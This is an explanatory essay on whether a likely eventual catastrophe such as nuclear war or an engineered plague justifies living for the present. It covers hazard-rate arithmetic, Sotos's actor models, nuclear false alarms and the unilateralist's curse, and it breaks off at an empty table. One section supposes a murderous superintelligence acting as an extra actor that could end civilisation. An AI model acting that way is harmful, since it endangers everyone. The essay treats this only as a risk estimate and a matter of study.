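# If someone will eventually cause a disaster, is it rational to live for the present?

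## The argument and what it assumes

Some technologies allow any one of several people, groups or states to cause a disaster for everybody without the others' agreement. How such actors should behave is a question for decision theory, which studies rational choice under uncertainty, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. One gloomy answer is that, with enough actors and enough time, somebody will cause the disaster and nobody can prevent it, so it is sensible to enjoy the present while it lasts.

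Nuclear weapons are the usual example. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In January 2026 they had an estimated 12,187 warheads, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles on high alert. Each government can launch without the consent of the other eight, and a catastrophe could occur even if none of them wanted one.

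Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, described to President Carter one way an unwanted launch might begin. On 9 November 1979 a test scenario of a missile attack accidentally entered the live warning display at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars, which were working normally, had detected no launches. Within six minutes, an emergency conference judged the attack false. No US nuclear forces went on higher alert.

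Harold Brown, the defense secretary, took this as reassurance that people would catch the system's errors in time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) is less reassuring. Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980, and a State Department adviser, Marshal Shulman, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that a similar fault might have ended worse at a time of serious tension with Moscow, when officials would have been jumpier. These false alarms make it hard to believe that the chance of an accidental war is exactly zero, and the argument needs only a nonzero chance to get started. A false alarm that people catch in six minutes is not a disaster, though, and nobody can estimate the chance of an accidental war from a handful of them.

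### The argument in six steps

1. Many actors can each cause the disaster alone.
2. Each of them has some chance of causing it in any given year.
3. So the disaster will eventually happen.
4. Nothing anyone does can change that.
5. When people can change nothing, the rational choice is the one with the most benefit now.
6. So everyone should maximise present benefits.

In these steps, an actor is a person, group or state that can cause the disaster without anyone else's consent. A disaster is an irreversible event that ends the benefits under discussion for everyone.

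No published text seems to state all six steps together. The version above joins parts that different writers put forward separately, often to reach quite different conclusions. *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, by the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow, comes close to steps 1 to 3. Writing before China had the bomb, Snow held that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness", within ten years at most if the arms race went on unchecked. No such explosion followed, though his forecast assumed that there would be no agreement on nuclear tests, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial one in 1963. One bomb going off by accident would also fall well short of a disaster in the strict sense. Snow himself rejected step 6. He thought the odds were so bad that states should accept limits on their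 arsenals, which makes sense only if step 4 is false.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned much the same thought into a model. Its two quantities are the number of actors who could end civilisation, n, and the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, p (Sotos calls them E and P). The model assumes that all the actors have the same p, that they act independently, and that the first to trigger the disaster ends civilisation for good. If n and p stay constant, the chance that civilisation survives falls towards zero over time.

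For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts n at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, because he counts only those who could end technical civilisation altogether. Someone who also considers a smaller nuclear war a disaster would put n at nine. Even with two actors, p must be no higher than about 1 in 2,900 for civilisation to have a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years. Sotos worries most that biotechnology will push n far above two. Almost 180,000 people authored five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques in an eight-year span, though he grants that far fewer of them engineer organisms today. He recommends developing defences quickly, since a working defence lowers n.

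Steps 4 to 6 also appear in more casual writing. Econlib (2008), an economics website, quotes the psychologist Drew Westen's remark that nothing is more irrational than a life spent fending off mortality, since no one has ever escaped it. This is the move from step 4 to step 5, applied to one person's death. KVPR's *Should we worry about cosmic calamity*, a public-radio commentary, applies it to an asteroid that humanity could not deflect, in which case "we might as well throw a doomsday party". A reader of AskPhilosophers, a site where philosophers answer the public's questions, reasons that the world might end at any time and nobody can compute the probabilities, and asks whether it is not therefore logical to live each day as if it may be the last, which, taken literally, would rule out studying for an exam next week.

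### Error, intent and harm that many cause together

An error is an act that unintentionally causes the disaster, through accident or misjudgement. The 1979 alarm could have led to one. Matt Korda, a researcher at SIPRI, worries particularly about misjudgement, because leaders in states drifting towards authoritarian rule may not receive accurate data in a nuclear crisis, and may not act rationally on what they do receive.

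Sotos combines errors and deliberate destruction in a single p, and lists greed and hate alongside ineptitude and designs that do not fail safe. This does not affect the arithmetic, but it matters when deciding what to do. Better warning systems and a second pair of eyes reduce errors but do little against a person who acquires the means of destruction in order to use them. In Sotos's model, a single actor of that kind, with p equal to one, ends civilisation at once, however careful the others are. An argument about well-meaning actors who make mistakes may therefore hold or fail regardless of how many people want to destroy the world.

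Step 1 is false of gradual pollution, because no single driver or power station can ruin the climate. The damage from pollution is the sum of many small and fairly certain harms, whereas the nuclear risk is made up of small chances of total harm. A driver who holds back reduces the damage slightly, while a state that decides not to build a weapon removes a chance of catastrophe and will probably never know whether that catastrophe would have happened.

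### Two meanings of "nothing anyone does can change that"

The argument depends mostly on step 4, whose wording covers two separate claims. Eventual certainty is the claim that no one can avoid the disaster forever, meaning that the probability that it has happened tends to one as time goes on. Fixed risk is the claim that no one can change the chance of disaster in any particular year.

Statisticians call that yearly chance, h, a hazard rate. It is the probability of disaster in a year, given that none has happened before. A life insurer uses the same quantity to estimate how likely a seventy-year-old is to die before turning seventy-one. When p is small and the actors are independent, h is about n times p, so nine actors, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, give an h of roughly 0.9 per cent.

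Eventual certainty does not imply fixed risk. Suppose h is one per cent for ever. Disaster is then certain in the long run, and the average wait for it is a hundred years. Now suppose that better safeguards bring h down to a tenth of a per cent and keep it there. Disaster is still certain in the long run, but the average wait is a thousand years. Step 3 is true in both cases, and yet somebody has changed a great deal. (Fixed risk does not imply eventual certainty either. A chance that nobody can influence may dwindle of its own accord, fast enough that the disaster may never come.)

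Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, an essay by the philosopher Mark Johnston, accepts that disaster is certain eventually. Even if humanity escapes the solar system in time, the universe will thin out until nothing recognisably human can exist in it. The timing is uncertain, and Johnston hopes that doom is far enough away for people to flourish first. Econlib replies similarly to Westen that trying to fend off death is rational because dying sooner is worse than dying later. A reader objected in the comments that this fails if fending off death means not living in the first place, which seems fair. Delaying a disaster requires sacrifices, and showing that people can delay it does not show that they should make those sacrifices.

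The nuclear risk does not appear to be fixed. After the 1979 alarm, as Odom and colleagues report, the Pentagon prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main warning system without advance coordination and warning to all concerned. That closed off one route to error but left others, and the Pentagon blamed the alarms of June 1980 on a failed 46-cent chip. During the conflict of May 2025, India struck Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, and according to SIPRI both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. SIPRI also thinks that nuclear dangers are now growing, partly because arms control has broken down. If that is right, governments' choices affect h, and different choices could have kept it lower. This evidence does not show how much lower, or suggest that anyone can get h to zero. Sotos regards it as unknown whether anything short of "pervasive and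 perfect surveillance" could bring p to zero.

Whether step 4 is true also depends on who "anyone" is. If the nine nuclear states all had the same p, one that disarmed completely would cut h by a ninth. If 180,000 biologists were all equally risky, one who gave up dangerous work would cut h by less than one part in a hundred thousand. Step 4 is therefore very nearly true for a single biologist, but false for all 180,000 acting together.

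Such a group may be stuck in what game theorists call an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Two rival states may both keep missiles on alert because each would feel exposed if it stood down by itself, even though both would be safer if both stood down. An equilibrium like this can keep h high even when every actor would prefer it lower. Restraint by one actor, which means giving up a benefit to lower the chance of disaster, may leave that actor worse off. But the risk is not fixed, because coordination, meaning arrangements by which several actors restrain themselves or one another, could still lower it.

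### Four things that "focus on the present" can mean

Step 5 is most plausible when the disaster is both fixed and close. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a warning system that reported a missile launch from a submarine off the coast of Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, later told his superior that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". With five minutes left and no way to stop the missile, present focus (choosing what gives the most benefit now, with little or no weight on later years) is correct. But this was another false alarm, so people can be wrong about having run out of time. The KVPR commentary adds that it is sometimes rational to pick up a shovel and sometimes a fiddle, and that people are not very good at telling which occasion they are in.

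A fixed risk of one per cent a year is very different from Odom's five minutes, because it leaves a 99 per cent chance of receiving next year's benefits. It is a good reason to skip precautions that cannot work, but it gives little reason to spend everything right away.

It also matters what people would actually do if they accepted step 6. At least four policies go by the name of focusing on the present:

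- Saving less. A household spends what it would otherwise have put aside for old age.
- Giving later benefits less weight. Economists express this with a discount rate, r, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less. At an r of 3 per cent, a benefit of 100 next year counts as about 97 today. The risk of disaster is a separate reason to mark down the future, so r leaves it out, and anyone who put it into both r and h would count it twice.
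- Dropping protective spending, for example on warning satellites or on research into vaccines.
- Taking part in the dangerous activity oneself, because its benefits come now. A state builds an arsenal, or a laboratory takes up the risky experiment that its competitors are already running.

Only dropping protection and taking part can directly raise h. Spending savings doesn't change the risk, and caring less about 2050 is only a change in attitude, though it may later lead a government to cut its safeguards. Dropping protection raises h if the protection was reducing the risk. Taking part raises h by adding an actor, which increases n, or by increasing the p of an existing one. If the risk were fixed, neither policy would do harm, so a government that acts on step 6 relies on the assumption of fixed risk far more than a pensioner who spends their savings.

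People easily shift between these policies. The personal web page *How would how I want to spend my life change*, whose author is worried about superhuman AI, assumes for simplicity that human extinction by 2030 is certain. It concludes that accumulating money is a bad strategy, and then that one should try to lower the risk of extinction. But trying to lower the risk makes sense only if extinction by that date is not certain, in which case some of the money might be useful.

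In a fishery, heavier fishing brings more benefit now but may also help cause a collapse. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) reviews economists' models of how much to harvest under such a threat. In a 1988 model by Reed, where the whole ecosystem may collapse, the best policy can be either more aggressive or more cautious than it would be without the threat. In a 2011 model by Polasky and colleagues, where the threatened change makes the stock less fertile without wiping it out, the threat leads to caution.

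## How small chances add up across actors and years

Steps 1 to 3 of the argument rest on a piece of arithmetic, and the model that Sotos published in 2017 is the simplest version of it. An actor with a yearly chance p of causing the disaster gets through a year without causing it with probability 1 − p. If n actors behave independently, the chance that all of them get through the year is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Over y years, it is 1 − p multiplied by itself ny times:

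survival for y years = (1 − p)ⁿʸ

This formula multiplies the number of actors by the number of years, so nine states over a century have the same 900 actor-years of exposure as 900 laboratories over a single year.

The median wait is the number of years, y, at which the chance of survival falls to one half. It equals ln 0.5 / (n ln(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the median is about 0.7/(np). The mean wait is longer, about 1/(np), because a few very long runs raise the average. About 37 per cent of runs last at least as long as the mean.

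At the illustrative p of 0.1 per cent each, the nine nuclear states have a combined h of about 0.9 per cent, which leaves only a 41 per cent chance of getting through a century without disaster. If all nine states halve their p, that chance rises to 64 per cent, and the median wait doubles from 77 years to 154. If one state disarms and the other eight change nothing, the chance rises from 41 to 45 per cent.

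In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) is mostly interested in large numbers of actors who each pose a tiny risk. In one of his cases, 10,000 actors each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing collapse. The chance of collapse within ten years is then about 1 per cent, and the median wait is nearly 700 years. Sotos also used PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, to count almost 180,000 authors who published on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He calculates that if all of them could make a civilisation-ending plague, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the median wait would be 3.8 years.

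At that rate, the chance of getting from the end of 2015 to late 2026 unharmed was about 14 per cent. The fact that we did is weak evidence that n or p is lower than the calculation assumes. Sotos thinks that a p of one in a million is probably too low for people who really know how to collapse civilisation, so on his view n is more likely to be wrong. Most people who publish on genetic techniques presumably lack that knowledge.

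Sotos also considers a variant in which n grows, as it would if a dangerous technology kept getting cheaper. If the 10,000 actors in his example increased by 3 per cent a year (an arbitrary rate) and p stayed the same, the median wait would drop from nearly 700 years to about 104, by which time there would be almost 220,000 actors.

Four years before Sotos, Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, proposed a similar model to explain why nobody has seen signs of intelligent aliens. He argues that every community of organisms that becomes space-faring soon uses its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetics, and then destroys itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. The security technologist Schneier (2022), in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, similarly infers that if small groups can destroy the species, "sooner or later they will." A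 reader commented that many people are working hard to prevent this. Schneier is right if n and p stay fixed, which is the assumption the reader is questioning.

### What a superintelligence would add

In a 2021 paper, Sotos uses the formula to estimate how much a machine superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain, would add to the risk that humans already pose. He treats it as one more actor able to use existing weapons and pathogens. If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the median wait until one does is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same yearly chance as a biologist makes it the 3,001st actor and shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is only 23 years, and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven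 hours.

The loss is the old median divided by n + 1. The old median is inversely proportional to n, so the loss is roughly proportional to 1/n². Sotos concludes that worries about superintelligence are "at most secondary" and that resources should go toward addressing the dangerous technologies themselves, biotechnology above all.

This depends heavily on assuming that the superintelligence has the same p as one biologist. Sotos considers one that is 100 times more dangerous and calls it equivalent to another 100 biologists, "hardly a newsworthy event". By his formula, it would shorten the median of 231 years by about seven and a half years. He then tries a p of 5 per cent a year, which is far above the 5 per cent over 92 years that scholars of existential risk gave, in a 2008 survey, for a superintelligence killing a billion people. This is equivalent to 50,000 biologists, and Sotos argues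 that the world will probably have 50,000 people with the necessary ability before it has a murderous superintelligence. But if the world has only the 3,000 of his first example when the superintelligence arrives, the median falls from 231 years to about 13, and the superintelligence is no longer a secondary risk.

The argument for giving superintelligence low priority therefore holds only if the risk from humans is already enormous. With 180,000 capable biologists, adding the same murderous superintelligence lowers the median only from 3.8 years to 3.0, because humans alone would probably end civilisation so soon. Sotos acknowledges this, pointing out that if humans alone have a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within twenty years, nothing else can add more than 1 percentage point to that chance.

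He also assumes that adding a superintelligence doesn't change everyone else's n and p, though his own paper gives a reason to doubt this. He expects software that outperforms people in only one or a few domains to make microbes easier to design, which would increase the number of people who can design a lethal one. A superintelligence would by definition have the same skills. If it shared them, the risk it added would include the risk from these extra human actors. If it improved vaccines instead, it might lower the total risk.

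### Actors who differ, and actors who affect one another

The formula gives every actor the same p. In reality p varies between actors, but Sotos shows that the formula still works as long as nobody's p exceeds about 0.1. An actor with three times the usual p then counts as three actors, and the chance of survival depends on the sum of everyone's p.

For a given sum of p across actors, the chance of survival is lower when p varies between them, though usually only slightly. If a thousand actors each have a p of 0.1 per cent, the chance that all of them get through the year is 37 per cent. In the extreme case where one actor has a p of 100 per cent and the rest have a p of zero, the sum is the same but the chance of survival is zero.

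One actor can account for nearly all of the risk, and studying typical actors would miss it. To cover the possibility that money is the real obstacle to making a plague, Sotos counts the 2,755 people and families with at least $1 billion. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a plague, the median wait is 251 years. If just one of them has a 15 per cent chance per year instead, the median wait falls to 4.2 years.

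Independence is a separate assumption, and for a given set of p's it is close to the most pessimistic one. If nine actors have a p of 0.1 per cent each, the chance that at least one of them causes the disaster this year is between 0.1 per cent and the sum of their p's, 0.9 per cent. It would be 0.1 per cent if all nine went wrong on exactly the same occasions, for example because they relied on the same faulty software. The chance of surviving a century would then be 90 per cent, compared with 41 per cent with independence.

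However, actors may also raise one another's p. In *Nuclear War*, the cryptographer Hellman recalls that an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev protested to President Kennedy that the Soviets could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber. The same navigational error would have been much less dangerous in a quieter month, so a model with a fixed p for each state leaves out much of what made the crisis frightening.

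The political scientist Joseph Nye raises a similar objection about years in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022). He argues that the chance of war was lower in 1963 precisely because it had been so high in 1962. People who think nuclear war is inevitable often compare the years to coin flips, but Nye thinks human interactions are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next.

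He is right that the yearly chance is not constant, but this matters less to the arithmetic than he implies. Because h is the chance of disaster given that none has happened before, we can use a different h for each year and multiply the values of 1 − h together. This gives the correct chance of avoiding disaster even when one year's events influence the next. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If the lower figure was right, and if he meant a war that would count as a disaster (Nye notes that he may not have), that single crisis carried as much risk as forty years at 1 per cent a year.

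Recent years may have been just as uneven. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimates that the world was playing Russian roulette with a nuclear-armed gun once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and once a year during the war. With a six-chambered gun, h rises from about 1.2 per cent to 17 per cent. These are one man's judgements, and events can hardly refute them, since even at 17 per cent a year the world had a 58 per cent chance of getting through the first three years of the war.

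### Not knowing the yearly chance

All these calculations treat h as known, but people are very unsure of it. Averaging the chance of lasting over the possible values of h gives a higher chance than using the average h. Suppose that h never changes and is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent, so that the average is 1 per cent. If people knew that h was exactly 1 per cent, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 0.004 per cent, or one in 23,000. With the two possibilities it is about 18 per cent, which is half the 37 per cent chance at the lower rate plus almost nothing from the higher rate.

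Surviving also changes what it is reasonable to believe about the risk. After one century without disaster, the probability that h is 0.1 per cent has risen from 50 to 86 per cent, and the expected chance of disaster in the next year has fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.35 per cent. The estimate has fallen because survival is evidence that h was probably the lower value all along, not because the world has become safer.

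Sotos's remark on distributions of p overlooks that uncertainty about a rate all actors share raises survival, sometimes enormously, even though differences among actors lower it slightly. In his 2017 paper, Sotos calculates that if many civilisations have the same median lifetime, only one in 10²⁴ will still exist after 80 times that long. But if one civilisation in a thousand is a hundred times safer than the others, more than half of those safer civilisations will still exist at that point, so the overall proportion is about one in 1,700. A typical civilisation would still have poor prospects, but a galaxy with a great many civilisations would have plenty of survivors, and the apparent absence of aliens would again be a puzzle.

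The same issue arises with different kinds of threat. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) consider a civilisation that must get past several independent threats, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. For each threat, they treat every survival rate between zero and one as equally likely. The average chance of getting past one threat is then 1/2, and the average chance of getting past five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. But suppose that a single unknown survival rate applied to all five, because a civilisation that handled one danger sensibly would probably handle the others sensibly too. The average chance of getting past all five would then be one in six. It is not obvious which assumption is closer to the truth, because competence at controlling missiles may or may not carry over to controlling pathogens.

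### When disaster really is certain

In the example with two possible rates, disaster is still certain eventually, because the chance of survival falls towards zero if either rate continues forever. Disaster is no longer certain only if h falls fast enough over time.

If the yearly chances of disaster are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of surviving forever is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)… As long as every h is below one, this product is above zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite.

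Since 1 − h is at most e^(−h), the whole product is at most e raised to the power of minus the sum. If the sum grows without limit, the product goes to zero. If the sum is finite, then from some year onwards the remaining chances add up to less than a half. The chance of a disaster after that year cannot exceed their sum, so the probability of surviving from then on is more than a half. The chance of reaching that year is also above zero, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the chance of never having a disaster is above zero.

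There is a chance of surviving for ever only if h falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all centuries is finite. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in every century after that. The chances add up to 20 per cent, and the probability of surviving for ever is about 81 per cent. If instead the chance is 10 per cent divided by the number of the century, it is 5 per cent in the second century and 1 per cent in the tenth. It still falls towards zero, but the sum grows without limit, so disaster is eventually certain.

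People would notice little difference between the two sequences in the first thousand years. The probability of surviving to the end of the tenth century is 81 per cent when the chance halves and 74 per cent when it shrinks more slowly. In the slower case, the median wait is more than 50,000 years, and the mean wait is infinite even though disaster is certain eventually. People could not work out from any finite record which sequence they were in, so no evidence could establish step 3 as a claim about eternity.

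Hellman overlooks this possibility in his essay on nuclear war. He imagines playing Russian roulette once a day with a 600-chambered revolver. The player has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month, and adding chambers, Hellman says, only delays the inevitable. He likewise argues that halving the world's stock of weapons would leave nuclear war just as inevitable, so people must give up the whole mentality of war. This is correct if the number of chambers stays fixed after each improvement. But if somebody doubled the number every day, the player's chance of ever being shot would be only about one in 300.

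According to Nye, supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons point out that people could halve the risk every year and still never reach zero. That is true of the risk in each year, but if it starts at 1 per cent, the total for all time is only 2 per cent. (Nye also says that a 1 per cent chance in 40 years becomes 99 per cent after 8,000 years, but at a constant rate it would be about 87 per cent.) He ends with a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and people cut it by a fifth every year, the total for all time is 5 per cent. Nye thinks people can live moral lives with that risk.

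Garwin's sum is right, but his condition is very demanding. The yearly chance would have to fall a thousandfold in about 31 years and then keep falling. New technologies would also have to add nothing to the total risk, or become safer just as fast. It is quite possible that the yearly chance will fall for a while and then stay at some low figure, in which case disaster is eventually certain, though perhaps not for a very long time.

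### What 81 years without nuclear war show

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If h, here the yearly chance of any nuclear war, had stayed constant over those 81 years, the chance of getting through them without one would have depended on h as follows.

| Constant yearly chance | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of getting through the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
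| 10% | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| 3% | 8% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 85% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |

The record is very strong evidence against a constant 10 per cent and counts somewhat against 3 per cent. It does little to separate 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent, because the record is only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent, yet the difference between those two figures matters most for the coming century. The record is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because only one state had the bomb until 1949.

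Most published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war lie within the range consistent with the record. A Wikiversity page, *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, lists a 2008 estimate by Hellman of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent and a 2013 estimate by Barrett and colleagues of 0.0001 to 7 per cent. According to the page, a constant 7 per cent is not plausible because it would have meant a 99 per cent chance of nuclear war within 70 years. In another study, Hellman tries to estimate the yearly chance only to the nearest power of ten, and considers 10 per cent almost surely too high. Even much lower yearly chances add up to a large risk over a lifetime. In an exchange of letters, Hellman and Dupuy discuss a risk of one in 500 a year, which comes to about one in six over the ninety years that a child born today might live.

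Snow's 1960 forecast does much worse. According to Nye, Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". In the address itself, Snow was a little more careful. He claimed "the certainty of statistical truth" for the prediction that some bombs will go off, and his ten-year deadline was conditional. Even if "certainty" means just a 90 per cent chance within ten years, the annual chance h would have to be about 21 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is less than one in a hundred million.

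The partial test ban of 1963 is a weak defence of Snow's prediction, which had assumed that there would be no agreement on tests. China had the bomb by 1964, within the six years he had allowed, and by the 1980s, on Hellman's figures, the United States and the Soviet Union together had 50,000 nuclear weapons. Most of what Snow feared about the arms race happened, but the explosions he predicted did not. His audience was choosing between two risks of unknown size. That was harder than the choice he presented to them, between a risk and a certainty, over which he said a sane man would not hesitate.

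Near misses might be better evidence about h than the absence of war. Hellman compares the first sixty-six years of the nuclear era to sixty-six coin tosses that all came up tails, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of heads, but he believes that risk analysis can get more out of the available data. Near misses are hard to convert into a probability, however. His essay on nuclear war reports 3,703 low-level false alerts in the United States in 1979 and the first half of 1980, or about 2,500 a year. If one such alert in a million led to war, false alerts alone would make h about 0.25 per cent. If one in 100,000 did, h would be about 2.5 per cent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and nearly all of those alerts were probably harmless.

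Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, estimates the risk of global catastrophe without using the history of false alarms. He assumes that people alive today are typical of everyone who will ever live, and so are unlikely to be among the very first. He calculates a 50 per cent chance that at least as many people are still to be born as have been born already, which gives a risk of about 0.2 per cent a year. The figure fits the nuclear record well enough, but it is a weak check on h, because the method would give much the same answer in a world without nuclear weapons. Anyone can find a recent landmark such as 1945 in hindsight, and Simpson himself warns against using the small number of births since then to forecast an imminent apocalypse.

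Survivorship bias also affects the record, because people can inspect it only if some have survived. If nuclear war always killed everybody, anyone who checked would find no past nuclear war, whether h was 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. How much to correct for this is controversial. Gerig and colleagues show that treating oneself as a random member of all the observers in the universe can make the outlook much worse. In one of their cases, the chance that a civilisation will last falls from 50 per cent to 7 per cent. The effect disappears if one also counts observers who merely might have existed, but the three researchers disagree about whether to do so.

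For nuclear war, the correction is probably modest, because a war would probably leave many survivors, who would know that it had happened. Suppose a war leaves the world with a tenth of the people it would otherwise have had. Of the people alive after 81 years, only about 0.2 per cent will have a clean record if h is 10 per cent, compared with 89 per cent if h is 1 per cent. Finding a clean record then favours 1 per cent over 10 per cent by a factor of about 450, rather than the more than 2,000 it would be without the correction for survivorship.

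## Why well-meaning actors cause harm that most of them would avoid

The calculations so far take p as given. Even if no actor wants a disaster, p can be above zero, partly because of accidents like the one at NORAD in 1979 and partly because of misjudgement. Misjudgement becomes more dangerous as the number of actors grows, even if every one of them is careful and means well.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a situation in which any one of several actors can do something that affects everybody. All of them want only what is best overall. Each estimates the act's net benefit and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but one positive estimate is enough for the act to happen, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Bostrom and his coauthors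 call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that publishing a certain laboratory result would do more harm than good, and that a careful laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of concluding the opposite and publishing it. If ten laboratories have the result and judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Sotos uses the same formula, except that the 5 per cent here is a chance per decision rather than per year. How much such misjudgements add to h depends on how often these decisions come up and how likely the act is to lead to disaster. If the ten laboratories face one such decision a year, and publication has a 1 per cent chance of leading to disaster, misjudgement adds about 0.4 percentage points to h. A single laboratory would add 0.05 percentage points.

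An actor who has held back once may also go ahead later, based on a new estimate that is no more reliable than the old one. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was likely enough to justify telling colleagues, and he did. According to Bostrom et al., this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later came to think he had overestimated the German threat.

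### Which acts the curse affects most

The idea comes from auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field of unknown size, the winner is probably the one that most overestimated it, so winners tend to pay too much. Bostrom and colleagues apply the idea to acts. In their model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so nobody is biased towards acting. If the true value is −1, a single actor wrongly approves 16 per cent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one approves is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

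The curse is much weaker for acts that are obviously terrible. If the true value is −3 and the errors are the same size, ten actors have only about a 1.3 per cent chance of producing a wrong approval. No government is likely to start a nuclear war because it slightly overestimated the benefits. The dangerous decisions are more likely to involve acts with real benefits and a small chance of disaster, where people who want the same thing can reach opposite conclusions.

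Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a reason to expect large errors in these cases: people have little data about rare catastrophes, so they must rely on models whose estimates differ widely. If the standard deviation of the errors were 3 instead of 1, actors would approve an act worth −3 as often as they approved the act worth −1 before.

Bostrom and colleagues give the secret of the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, by their count, four governments knew the mechanism and had each decided to keep it secret, though five had tested such a bomb by 1968. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite. They pieced the mechanism together and published it, arguing that the benefits outweighed the harm of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and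 South Africa to build the bomb.

Another example is horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) points out that it took only one team to synthesise and publish the horsepox genome, even though other researchers might have refrained for fear of helping somebody make a weapon.

Neither example fits the model perfectly. Secrecy suited the governments that had the hydrogen bomb, so they may not have been thinking only of the common good. The fact that other virologists didn't do the horsepox experiment is evidence against it only if they considered it and decided against it, not if they lacked the money or interest. In the title of a 2018 article, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Unilateralist’s curse* recommends, Gregory Lewis only asks whether horsepox was a case of the curse. It is also unclear whether either publication was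 a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to judge the hydrogen-bomb article.

Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859. He expected them to do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin was not purely altruistic, since he also wanted something to hunt.

### The principle of conformity

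Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under it, actors who care about the common good and can each act alone should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone followed the principle. They describe three ways of applying it, which require quite different things of the actors.

Under collective deliberation, the actors share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. They need to know who the others are, have time to talk, and be able to share the data safely. Safe sharing may be impossible when the dispute is about whether to release that data. The actors may also still disagree after deliberating.

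Under what the paper calls meta-rationality, each actor corrects its own estimate without talking to anyone. It asks what the act would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, because its own decision makes a difference only in that case. If acts are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary about as much as the errors in the estimates, an actor on its own should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1. An actor doesn't have to identify the others, but it has to notice that it is in this situation, know roughly how many others there are and how accurate they are, and trust them to make the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this, partly because the value of a real act is seldom a single number.

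Under moral deference, actors keep their own opinions but let the group, or one member of it, decide. Even an arbitrary rule such as letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because one person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. More realistically, actors could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, where a vote is impossible, act only if they think a majority would approve. Moral deference takes less calculation than meta-rationality, but people must be willing to obey a decision they think is wrong.

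Laws also have to cover everyone who can act. If any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphates, national laws would leave the decision to the country most eager to do it. Scientists have sometimes agreed on their own limits where laws fell short. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

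The table shows how five actors with the errors described above would do under different rules. A perfect rule would score 0 per cent in the middle column and 100 per cent in the last.

| What the five actors do | Chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
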